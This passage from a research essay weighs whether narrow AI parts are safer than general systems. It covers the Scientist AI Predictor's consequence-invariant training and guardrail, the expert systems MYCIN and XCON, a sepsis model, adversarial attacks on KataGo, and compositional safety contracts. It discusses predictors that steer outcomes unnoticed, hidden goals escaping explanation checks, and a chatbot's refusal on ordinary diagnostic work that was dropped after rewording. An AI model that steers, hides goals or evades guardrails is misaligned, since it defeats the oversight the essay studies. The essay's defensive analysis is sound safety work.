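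This objection is right about hand-written rules and most narrow planners, and it gives a good reason to prefer them, since engineers can limit the range of possible plans. It does not hold for a general planner of the kind Karnofsky had in mind, or for today's language models, which can write plans of any kind, including plans that give them more access. Neither argument shows how often a real system would recommend such a plan, or that people would accept it.

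### A general predictor that gains nothing from its effects

The strongest answer to these worries is a proposal for a general system rather than a narrow one. Bengio and colleagues, many of them at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, call this system the Scientist AI Predictor. In their 2026 paper, they trace unintended goals to two sources. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, and a model that developers reward for pleasing people learns to choose outputs for their effects. The Predictor's training is meant to remove both sources.

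The first source of goal-directed behaviour is the training data. Before training, a separate process labels each statement as either a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or a record that somebody said something. For example, "the Earth accelerates upwards" becomes "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards", which is true even though the original claim is false. During training, the Predictor also estimates whether the claim itself is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why people made it. A threat or a plea to stay switched on therefore becomes evidence about whoever wrote it, and training does not push the Predictor to produce similar text.

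The second source of goal-directed behaviour is the reward. The Predictor takes a question and returns a probability. Training penalises it only for differing from the Bayesian posterior, the probability implied by a set of starting assumptions and a fixed collection of data. Developers must not reward it for anything that happens after they release an answer, or use such results to choose between versions. They can add later events to the data for a future Predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

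Bengio and colleagues call training of this kind consequence-invariant. Their example is a number that moves one step to the right or left at a time. The Predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 by publishing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. All of its forecasts would be accurate, so testing their accuracy would not reveal the steering.

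The formal definition tests for steering by rearranging possible futures. It covers every rearrangement that leaves the past unchanged and keeps every event as likely as before under the starting assumptions. Here, one such rearrangement is a mirror image that swaps right and left. A consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image answers to mirror-image questions, so if it publishes a 75% chance of a step to the right at position 5, it must publish a 75% chance of a step to the left at position –5. A predictor that steers towards 10 fails because it pushes to the right in both places.

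As the paper acknowledges, a Predictor that steers towards zero still passes the test, because mirroring leaves that behaviour unchanged. In general, the protection is limited by the number of suitable rearrangements. The Bayesian posterior always passes, but a half-trained Predictor will usually fail because of its random errors. The paper therefore applies the requirement to training, which must give a Predictor and its mirror image the same score and treat them alike.

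The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. For example, developers can ask what would happen if it published a 99% chance that the bank will fail. If several forecasts would be accurate if published, ordinary code outside the Predictor selects one using a human-written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. As a guardrail, the same code queries the Predictor before releasing an answer to estimate how much the release would increase the chance of a harm that people have specified. It withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

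### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

If training reached its target exactly, the Predictor would be honest, and the only remaining question would be whether honest answers behind the guardrail were safe enough. Real training stops short of the target, and the paper's main theorem is about what might go wrong during training.

It defines a dangerous Predictor as one that would raise the risk of the specified harm above a chosen limit, even with the guardrail in place. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous Predictor must underestimate the harm, and for the harms in question it must do so repeatedly and in a consistent pattern.

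The paper's example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which might take 100 harmful replies to each. The guardrail would have to pass all 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the proportion that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10<sup>–20,000</sup>.

The theorem itself does not assume independence. It sorts Predictors into bands by their distance from the target. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest proportion of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase the proportion in any band. Before training, the network's numbers are still random. If at most one in a billion Predictors in any band was dangerous at that point, and training could increase that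 proportion at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short if one accepts that the second quantity has a limit. The result is reassuring only if both quantities are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove. They expect the first to be small because dangerous patterns are so specific, and the second because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards them. They say that neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. Experiments could show that an estimate was too low, but not that it was right.

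The weakest step is the claim about rarity. A neural network's errors are often connected, since one internal change can affect thousands of answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, for example, also changed its answers on unrelated subjects. If a single fault can cause all 10,000 errors, the calculation for the chatbot is irrelevant. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors happened to barely affect the training score.

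Bengio and colleagues have a plausible reply to this example. GPT-4o seems to have adopted a malicious character learned from its training text, but a Predictor that treats text as evidence about whoever wrote it should not adopt one. This reply depends on a labelling process for which the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm.

Leela learned some planning from training that only required it to match target probabilities, so a Predictor that has to forecast what people and companies will do may well learn to plan too. The paper responds that predicting a planner is different from choosing one's own answers to achieve a goal. It argues that a hidden goal would have to either appear in the system's explanations for its estimates or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. However, it concedes that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, so the explanations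 might not reveal a hidden goal.

Commercial developers might also find it hard to follow the rule about choosing versions. Even if they never train the Predictor on its effects, keeping the version whose answers brought in the most customers still selects for those effects, as in the population-based training experiments.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem leaves out several important dangers. It does not cover honest errors, such as when the data do not show that a chemical is poisonous, so the Predictor underestimates the danger and the guardrail lets the answer through. The argument also assumes that nobody has selected the data so that honest conclusions from them lead to harm. It does not cover misuse, so a person who wants to do damage could benefit from accurate answers. It also applies to one Predictor at a time and does not cover what happens when several interact.

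The proposal's rule about training is its most useful part for the comparison with expert systems, and developers could also apply it to narrow models. AlphaFold already comes close to following it, because it learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and the effects of its predictions could not improve its score. The news recommender that counts clicks over ten rounds is just as narrow but breaks the rule. Training on a fixed record is therefore a better sign than a narrow domain that a learned model has no incentive to influence the world through its outputs.

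The rule cannot protect against a loop that somebody builds around the finished model. The paper does not cover the safety of agents that use the Predictor, but describes one possible arrangement in which outside code consults both the Predictor and an untrusted agent. Even if the Predictor in that arrangement had no goals, the complete system would still be an agent.

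## Explicit rules compared with learned behaviour

Premise 2 also claims that people can specify what a narrow system should do and check that it does so. This should be easy with an expert system, because someone has already written down its rules. People can trace how it reached a conclusion, search its rules for contradictions and gaps, and prove that it will never give a particular output. Nobody has a reliable way to do these things with a large neural network. But an expert system can pass all of these checks and still give bad advice, because its rules may be wrong about the world.

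### What people can check in a rule base

MYCIN let physicians trace its reasoning during a consultation. Typing WHY displayed the rule that had prompted the latest question, and typing HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes a companion program that used this tracing to guide experts to defects in MYCIN's rules.

Contradictions are harder to spot by eye. Suppose a plumber adds a fifth rule to the boiler program: IF the pressure is low, THEN the water must stay on, so that the boiler can refill. This is sensible by itself, but if the floor is also wet, Rules 2 and 4 conclude that the water must go off. A checking program can find the conflict before there is a leak. It detects that Rules 4 and 5 have opposite conclusions, works backwards to the facts each rule requires, and looks for a situation in which both sets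 of facts hold, such as low pressure and a wet floor.

A checker can also look for gaps in the rules. If the pressure can be low, normal or high, the floor wet or dry, and the tenants at home or out, there are twelve possible situations. The original four rules produce a conclusion in six. In two others, the pressure is normal and the floor is dry, so there is nothing to report. The remaining four combine low pressure with a dry floor or normal pressure with a wet one. A plumber would probably want a rule for those, since low pressure and a dry floor could mean a leak inside a wall.

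Proofs about the program work the same way as the one for the tenants' warning. For example, the program will never order the water shut off while the pressure is high, because only Rule 4 gives that order, and Rule 4 depends on Rule 2, which requires low pressure. This holds as long as nobody can enter both low and high pressure at once.

Listing every possible situation becomes impractical for larger rule bases, since forty yes-or-no facts produce about a trillion combinations. Checking programs compare the rules with each other instead. Five hundred rules form 124,750 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly, although contradictions that depend on long chains of rules take more work to find.

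How well software can check rules also depends on the language they are written in. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a system that AT&T used to put together orders for telephone equipment. The software detected many contradictions automatically when engineers compiled the product knowledge. To allow this, the engineers had to use a very simple language, with no way to express "not" and no full version of "or". Wright and colleagues had no major problems describing telephone equipment this way, but people would miss "not" in some other subjects, such as medicine.

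Researchers can prove properties of neural networks if the networks are small. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for networks of 300 neurons each that advised aircraft on avoiding collisions. The inputs were a few numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so the researchers could state exactly what the networks should do. Large language models are far bigger, and nobody has defined "dangerous advice" exactly enough to prove anything about it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that machine learning has not yet caught up with good practice in formal software verification.

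A proof can show what follows from a program's rules, but not whether those rules match the world. The boiler program has been proved never to order the water off while the pressure is high. If a pipe bursts under high pressure, the program will report a stuck relief valve and, as proved, leave the water running. The proof cannot show that leaks occur only at low pressure, and it cannot reveal a broken gauge. To find such problems, people have to test the rules on real cases, just as they do with learned models.

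### MYCIN's blinded test

Each of MYCIN's rules carried a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion, from –1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Most fell between these extremes. If one rule supported a diagnosis of streptococcus at 0.7 and another at 0.4, MYCIN started with 0.7 and added 40% of the remaining 0.3, for a total of 0.82.

A physician could trace the 0.82 to two rules, but the 0.7 and the 0.4 were experts' estimates. The formula also treated the rules as separate evidence. If both depended on the same laboratory smear, the total would rise without any new information, so the confidence assigned to a fully traceable conclusion could still be too high.

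*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), the best-known test of the program, compared MYCIN with physicians on ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases, which had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The comparison also included the treatment each patient actually received.

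Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5–62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
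| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN also recommended drugs sparingly. The treating physicians never missed a treatable infection either, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed at most one.

This was an impressive result for hand-written rules, and the blinding makes it hard to dismiss. But the best specialist's prescriptions received only two fewer acceptable ratings than MYCIN's, which is too small a difference to show that MYCIN was better. Every patient also had the kind of illness the program was built for, and people had already turned the records into tidy summaries.

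The ratings also show that it is hard to specify what a medical program should do when experts disagree. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four of the eight evaluators had also chosen penicillin, while the other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. A programmer could check MYCIN's rules against either standard, but that wouldn't show which standard is right.

### XCON and the cost of keeping rules true

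The other famous expert system of the period, first called R1 and later XCON, had a job with much clearer right answers. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose their own combinations of computer parts. XCON added any parts a customer had forgotten and worked out where everything should go. In *The Formative Years*, XCON's designer, McDermott (1981), gives an unusually frank account of how it acquired its rules.

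McDermott had a working prototype of about 250 rules by April 1979 and guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, because unusual orders had turned out to require twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

The DEC engineers who supplied this knowledge could not simply recite it. They mostly noticed omissions when they saw the program make a mistake. On two parts of the job, they swore they had explained everything relevant, but they were wrong. El-Mhamdi and colleagues connect this sort of difficulty with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell". It also limits automatic searches for gaps, because a checker can find combinations of listed facts that the rules don't cover, but not a fact that nobody listed.

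DEC tested the program on 50 recent orders in late 1979. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour each on most of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix and nearly all in finer details than human configurers worked out. The experts were delighted, and DEC put the program to use, expecting it to get at least 90% of orders right soon.

Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data people had entered, and confusion on the part of the person reporting. The first three were faults in the program's own knowledge, which suggests that such faults affected roughly a quarter of the orders. McDermott's explanation was that the program had so far processed only a tiny fraction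 of the orders customers could place.

The program became very useful to DEC, but it kept growing. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an insider's account of AI at DEC, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) describe its later development.

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
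| June 1980, after a complete rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The 1980 rewrite shows that explicit rules can become hard to understand. McDermott had added knowledge piece by piece, which left many redundant rules and some roundabout ways of doing easy things. Four people rewrote the program with a third fewer rules, and it could do slightly more than before. McDermott concluded that adding rules gradually, which seemed unavoidable, tends to make a rule base convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand.

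According to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987 but was becoming harder to change. This was a problem because about half of its rules changed every year as DEC's products did, or around 60 rules a week. Wright and colleagues add that the product knowledge had become too complex for any one person to maintain, so DEC had to divide the rules into modules and have its staff specialise.

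Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system without updates would quickly become obsolete. A neglected rule base keeps running, and its rules may still be consistent, but they describe products the company no longer sells. Each update also requires repeating any proof that depended on the old rules, although a computer can do much of that automatically.

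Anyone could read a single XCON rule, but the system had 6,200 of them, too many for one person to keep in mind. It was still much more transparent than a neural network, where reading a single weight reveals almost nothing. But people who describe expert systems as transparent tend to picture one as small as the boiler program.

### Why expert systems fail suddenly

A system is brittle if its performance drops sharply just outside the cases it was built for, often without warning. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe expert systems as operating on a high plateau of competence, then falling off a cliff at the edge of their knowledge. People also do worse outside their expertise, but they are competent over a wider range and their performance declines more gradually. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on what usually goes wrong with machines, and finally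 on crude fixes.

Lenat and Feigenbaum illustrate brittleness with a hypothetical program for diagnosing skin diseases. When someone describes a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, the program diagnoses measles.

When the program prompts for the patient's age, the user enters the car's age, which is ten. The user then reports that there are spots on the body and what colour they are. These answers satisfy the conditions of the measles rule, so the rule fires. No rule checks whether the patient is alive, because the programmers had only living patients in mind. To detect the mistake, the program would need to contain two facts that are not about skin: that only living things get diseases and that cars are not alive.

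The programmers could add a question about whether the patient is human. That would exclude cars, but not a child with red paint on her arms. Each fix like this addresses a mistake that somebody has already thought of.

Real programs depended on similar assumptions. Physicians using MYCIN had to make sure that an infection was possible. The program's opening instructions, reproduced in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, read: "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection."

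If an unfamiliar case matches no rule, an expert system reaches no conclusion, which is often the safest result. The danger comes from cases that are unlike anything the builders considered but happen to satisfy a rule's conditions, because the output then looks the same as it would for an ordinary case. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy's remark that expert systems "usually do not recognize their own limitations".

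The kind of knowledge in the rules makes this worse. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) distinguishes systems that reason from first principles, which were too slow for large practical problems, from "middle road" systems, which mostly apply experts' knowledge through ready-made tactics. A middle-road rule leaves out the reason it works. For example, a rule that diagnoses measles from spots leaves out the virus that causes the disease, so it lacks the knowledge that lets a physician see why the rule doesn't apply to a car.

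Lenat's remedy was to give programs a huge store of common sense. In the 1980s, the Cyc project began writing down basic facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, and its staff continued for decades. Large language models later learned much of this knowledge from text, and a current one would have little trouble recognising rust.

A difficulty for the argument for narrow parts is that a system needs knowledge from outside its domain to detect that a case lies outside it. Developers who leave out that knowledge to prevent wider harm also remove the system's best chance of detecting when it should not answer. A person or another program can do the checking instead, but then the system's safety depends on something besides its own narrowness.

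### Narrow learned models at the edge

Learning from data does not stop a narrow model from being brittle. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had trained it on hundreds of thousands of patient records from three health systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

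Such models are commonly judged by how often they give a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%, but the result in Michigan was 63%. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model issued alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. About one alert in eight was correct. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not already given them antibiotics in time.

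The model had no way to signal that it was performing worse in Michigan than on Epic's data, and it kept producing scores. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the same hospital had to switch it off in April 2020, when changes in the mix of patients during the COVID-19 pandemic led to spurious alerts. This was a statistical version of the error with the car and measles, since patients now had familiar signs for an unfamiliar reason.

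STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the original version did about as well as guessing when they counted only the scores from before doctors acted on their own suspicions. Much of its apparent skill had come from data that reflected what the doctors already suspected.

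Epic's secrecy contributed to these problems. The original model was a fairly simple weighted formula that outsiders could have read, but Epic did not publish it. Readers would probably have seen that some inputs depended on doctors' own decisions, though they could not have told from the formula how well it would work in Michigan.

Go programs are a purer case, since the rules of the game never change and there are no missing records. KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though it was weak enough for amateurs to beat easily.

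The opponent's main trick was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The trick was simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a good amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

KataGo had played many millions of games against itself, but evidently very few like this. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three fixes for the weakness, including training on the losing positions and using a different type of network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but new opponents trained against each repaired program still won most of their games.

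So brittleness can occur in the middle of a domain as well as at its edge. Rule bases have a modest advantage here because people can search written rules for situations they don't cover. Nobody found KataGo's blind spot by inspecting its weights, and finding it required a second program built for that purpose. But no hand-written Go program has come close to KataGo's strength, so there was no safer rule-based alternative of similar strength.

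### DXplain against language models

Direct comparisons between expert systems and general models are rare. One of the best is *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025), which tested DXplain against GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5. DXplain is a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. It covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 clinical findings, with hundreds of thousands of entries linking them. A physician enters the findings, and DXplain returns a ranked list of diseases that could explain them.

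The researchers used 36 difficult cases based on real patients. As far as they could tell, nobody had published these cases, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The cases' writers had removed any finding that would have made the diagnosis obvious. Each system had to list 25 possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the right one was among them.

| System | Right diagnosis listed, without laboratory results | Right diagnosis listed, with laboratory results |
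|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 20 of 36 (56%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| GPT-4 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |

DXplain came first both times, beating GPT-4 by three cases when laboratory results were included, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The laboratory that develops DXplain ran the study, which is a reason for some caution, though the people who entered the cases did not know the diagnoses.

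DXplain also had more human help. The language models received each case as ordinary text, but for DXplain, three physicians marked up each case and two members of the research team translated the findings into the program's vocabulary. The figures in the table come from runs that used all the findings. When the team entered only the findings that at least two physicians considered relevant, DXplain's score with laboratory results fell to 23 of 36, the same as GPT-4's. In a sample of the cases, half of the findings marked relevant were marked by only one of the three physicians, so the selection depended heavily on who did it.

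The study's account of DXplain's mistakes is its most useful part for judging explicitness. The knowledge base contained all 36 diseases, yet DXplain missed nine in every version of the test. In one case, the disease's profile lacked a relevant blood protein. In another, a patient with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, had had chest pain for three weeks, and DXplain counted that duration too heavily against the diagnosis. Its developers can find and correct both entries. In other cases, the symptoms were vague and the disease was rare, and DXplain favours common diseases when the evidence is weak. Physicians can see that policy and argue about it.

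Nobody could explain the language models' misses in this way. Feldman and colleagues also note that such models can give different answers to the same input and invent facts. Gemini stopped halfway through its cases, replying that it was only a language model, and continued after the researchers reworded the request. Still, each language model found four of the nine diagnoses that DXplain missed. At least one of the three systems found the right diagnosis in 33 of the 36 cases, though a physician would have had to read up to 75 suggestions to benefit.

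GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 are now very old models. A newer study, led by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School (HealthDay, 2026), tested 21 general-purpose language models on 29 standardised cases during 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*). Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, says that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. They did consistently badly at the earlier stage of listing possible diagnoses.

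This 90% can't be compared directly with DXplain's 72%, because Feldman's cases were hard and lacked the decisive findings, while the newer models got their high scores with all the case information. The newer study compared language models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether DXplain would still come first. But language models are weak at listing possible diagnoses, which is what DXplain is designed to do, so a program like it could help.

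None of these studies measured safety directly. A missed tear in the aorta, which can kill a patient within hours, counted the same as a missed minor illness. The DXplain study did not assess the other 24 diagnoses on each list, some of which might have led a physician to choose a harmful treatment. It also did not test whether physicians did better with the program's advice. All the cases were medical, and a brittle program performs best within the field it was built for.

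Rare failures are even harder to measure. MYCIN's treatments missed no treatable infection in ten cases, but with a true failure rate of 26%, it would have had a 5% chance of missing none. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand cases, testers need about 3,000 cases without a failure, and those cases have to resemble the ones the system will handle in use.

Explicit rules can avoid this problem for some failures. A programmer could prove that a rule base never recommends penicillin once a physician has entered that the patient is allergic to it. Three thousand tests without a failure would not prove the same of a language model, though a hospital could put a hand-written allergy check between the model and the prescription. Both methods work only if someone has recorded the allergy.

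## Composition in theory: when the safety of parts carries over

Suppose a hospital has two small expert systems. The diagnosis program has the rule: IF the patient has a fever AND a stiff neck AND sensitivity to light, THEN suspect bacterial meningitis. It prescribes nothing. The prescribing program has the rule: IF the diagnosis is bacterial meningitis, THEN prescribe penicillin. This rule omits allergies because clinicians at this hospital always check for them before entering a diagnosis.

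Both programs are safe as the hospital uses them. But meningitis can kill within hours, so an engineer saves time by sending the diagnosis program's output straight to the prescribing program. A patient then arrives with a fever, a stiff neck, sore eyes and a severe penicillin allergy. The diagnosis program reports probable meningitis, the prescribing program orders penicillin, and nobody asks about allergies.

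The engineer left the rules in both programs unchanged but removed the clinician, whose check had made the prescribing program safe even though it was not part of that program. Once the programs were connected, the prescribing program also treated a suspicion as a diagnosis, because it has no way to tell them apart.

Premise 3 of the argument for narrow parts is that a larger system inherits the safety of its parts. This is false for the hospital's two programs, even though both are narrow, readable and free of goals.

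### Safe sets with a dangerous union

Spera (2026) gives a general model of this kind of failure in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A capability is anything a system can do, such as searching for flights or issuing a prescription. Rules specify which capabilities together make another one available. The closure of a set of capabilities is the set itself plus everything a system can reach from it by applying these rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

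The proof that safety can be lost needs only three capabilities, u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub> and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule: u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> together make f available.

- The closure of {u<sub>1</sub>} is {u<sub>1</sub>}, because the rule also requires u<sub>2</sub>. This set is safe.
- The closure of {u<sub>2</sub>} is {u<sub>2</sub>}, because the rule also requires u<sub>1</sub>. This set is safe too.
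- The closure of {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>} is {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, f}, which is unsafe.

In the hospital example, u<sub>1</sub> stands for producing a diagnosis without a clinician, u<sub>2</sub> for turning any diagnosis into a prescription, and f for prescribing without an allergy check.

If every rule had just one condition, this failure could not occur, because two sets could never reach anything together that neither could reach alone. Inspecting parts one at a time can therefore rule out a hazard with a single ingredient, but not one that takes a combination. This limits how far Kletz's slogan, "What You Don't Have Can't Leak", applies to assembled systems. If none of a company's twenty warehouses stores methyl isocyanate, the company has none to leak. But if one warehouse stores bleach and another stores ammonia, the company has the ingredients of a toxic gas that neither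 warehouse could produce alone.

Finding a closure is the same procedure as forward chaining in the boiler program. In *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera proves that the two are equivalent for if-then rules whose conditions are joined by "and" and never include "not". The theorem therefore applies directly to simple expert systems. In the boiler program, neither low pressure nor a wet floor leads to a conclusion on its own, but together they lead to an order to shut off the water.

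Spera grants that the mathematics is elementary and old. Logicians have long understood how conclusions can follow from combined premises, and security engineers have dealt for decades with attackers who combine permissions that look harmless separately. The newer part of the work is an attempt to measure how often AI systems encounter such joint dependencies. Spera examined 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

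The 42.6% figure shows that the structure behind the theorem is common in ordinary tasks, not that 42.6% of those tasks were dangerous. A typical joint dependency might be that booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The figure depends partly on an automatic method for spotting dependencies, which the same team applied to both benchmarks. Tests on two further benchmarks had not yet been done.

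Another of Spera's results is closer to the hospital's mistake. On recorded tasks whose steps finished at different times, a standard workflow planner started a step before all its requirements were present in 38.2% of the cases with a joint dependency. A planner that checked every requirement never started a step early, as the theory guarantees.

The hospital could patch its system by making the penicillin rule fire only if the patient's record rules out an allergy, so Spera's conclusion that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design" is too strong. Spera's model cannot represent this kind of repair well, because it assumes that adding a capability can only increase what a system can reach, and so it cannot include a part that prevents something. The theorem therefore shows that safety does not carry over automatically, but it does not rule out guarantees that depend on how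 parts restrict one another.

### Guarantees with conditions

In computer science, a "safety property" is a requirement that nothing bad ever happens. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes it as a property that can become false only by being violated at some instant. "No allergic patient is ever prescribed penicillin" is a safety property, because if it is false, the hospital issued such a prescription at a particular moment. "Every patient with meningitis eventually gets treatment" is not a safety property, because treatment could still come however long a patient has waited.

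This meaning of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. A prescribing program that never prescribes anything satisfies the requirement about allergies, but patients with meningitis die untreated. The hospital can address this by adding a requirement with a deadline, such as "Every patient with meningitis gets treatment within an hour." This is also a safety property, because any violation occurs at a definite moment, when the hour runs out.

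To show that connected parts have a safety property, engineers can give each part a contract, which states what the part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. They can then use the assume-guarantee rule:

*If M<sub>1</sub> ensures P whenever A holds, and M<sub>2</sub> ensures A, then M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> together ensure P.*

In the hospital, M<sub>1</sub> is the prescribing program and P is the requirement that no patient allergic to penicillin is prescribed it. The program ensures P only under the assumption A that every diagnosis it receives is for a patient without a penicillin allergy. The diagnosis program guarantees nothing about allergies, so it cannot serve as M<sub>2</sub>. If the engineer had written these contracts down, the mismatch would have been visible before anyone connected the programs.

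Adding a third program, a gate, between the other two fixes this. The gate looks up the patient's record and passes on the diagnosis only if the patient is recorded as having no penicillin allergy. It sends everyone else to a clinician, including patients with no allergy information on record.

| Program | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis program | Staff have entered the symptoms correctly | It suspects meningitis only if its rule's conditions hold |
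| Gate | The allergy record is correct | It passes on diagnoses only for patients without a penicillin allergy |
| Prescribing program | Every diagnosis it receives is for a patient without a penicillin allergy | It never prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient |

The gate now ensures A, and the prescribing program ensures P whenever A holds, so together they ensure P. But the gate assumes that the record is correct, and the hospital's staff have to ensure that because no program in the chain can.

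This proof uses no facts about the diagnosis program. The hospital could replace that program with a large language model, and P would still hold as long as the model had no way around the gate. Contracts can therefore let people use a part they cannot check, if parts they can check stand between it and the harm. This helps systems that mix rules and learned models, but the guarantee covers only penicillin allergies. The language model might still mistake a migraine for meningitis, and the patient would then get an unnecessary antibiotic.

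Researchers have begun to write contracts for AI agents in this way. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The contract assumes that a separate service supplies valid authorisation and requires the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit. It applies to the agent's sequence of tool calls, so people can tell whether the agent has exceeded the limit without interpreting the model's internal numbers.

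### When each part relies on the other

The assume-guarantee rule is straightforward when only one part relies on the other, but parts often rely on each other, which makes the reasoning circular.

Abadi and Lamport illustrate this with two small programs. Each program has a number that starts at 0, and it repeatedly replaces that number with a copy of the other program's number. Suppose each program's contract is that its own number will always be 0 if the other number is always 0. Together, the two contracts guarantee that both numbers will always be 0, even though the reasoning seems circular. For either number to change, one program would have to change its number first, while the other number was still 0, and that would break its contract.

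Now suppose each program's contract is that its number will eventually become 1 if the other number does. The same two programs also satisfy this contract, because each would copy the 1 once it appeared. But both numbers start at 0, so the programs copy zeros forever. The earlier argument fails here because it relies on there being a first wrong step, and neither program ever takes one. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

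A hospital could easily make this mistake. Its ward program might mark a patient's allergies as checked only after the pharmacy program has, while the pharmacy program waits for the ward program. Each program does its job if the other does, but because both are waiting, the allergies are never checked.

Circular reasoning is therefore valid for safety properties, but only under certain conditions. Each part must keep its guarantee until after another part has broken an assumption, so that the parts cannot all fail at the same instant. The guarantees must also concern different parts. Abadi and Plotkin prove the principle in *A Logical View of Composition* by going through a system's history one step at a time. If every guarantee has held so far, the part that acts next has had its assumption met, so its guarantee holds for one more step.

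This kind of reasoning also works for learned systems if something enforces the contracts. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular contracts for groups of agents that learn from rewards. Each agent has its own shield and may rely on the others to meet their obligations as long as it meets its own.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

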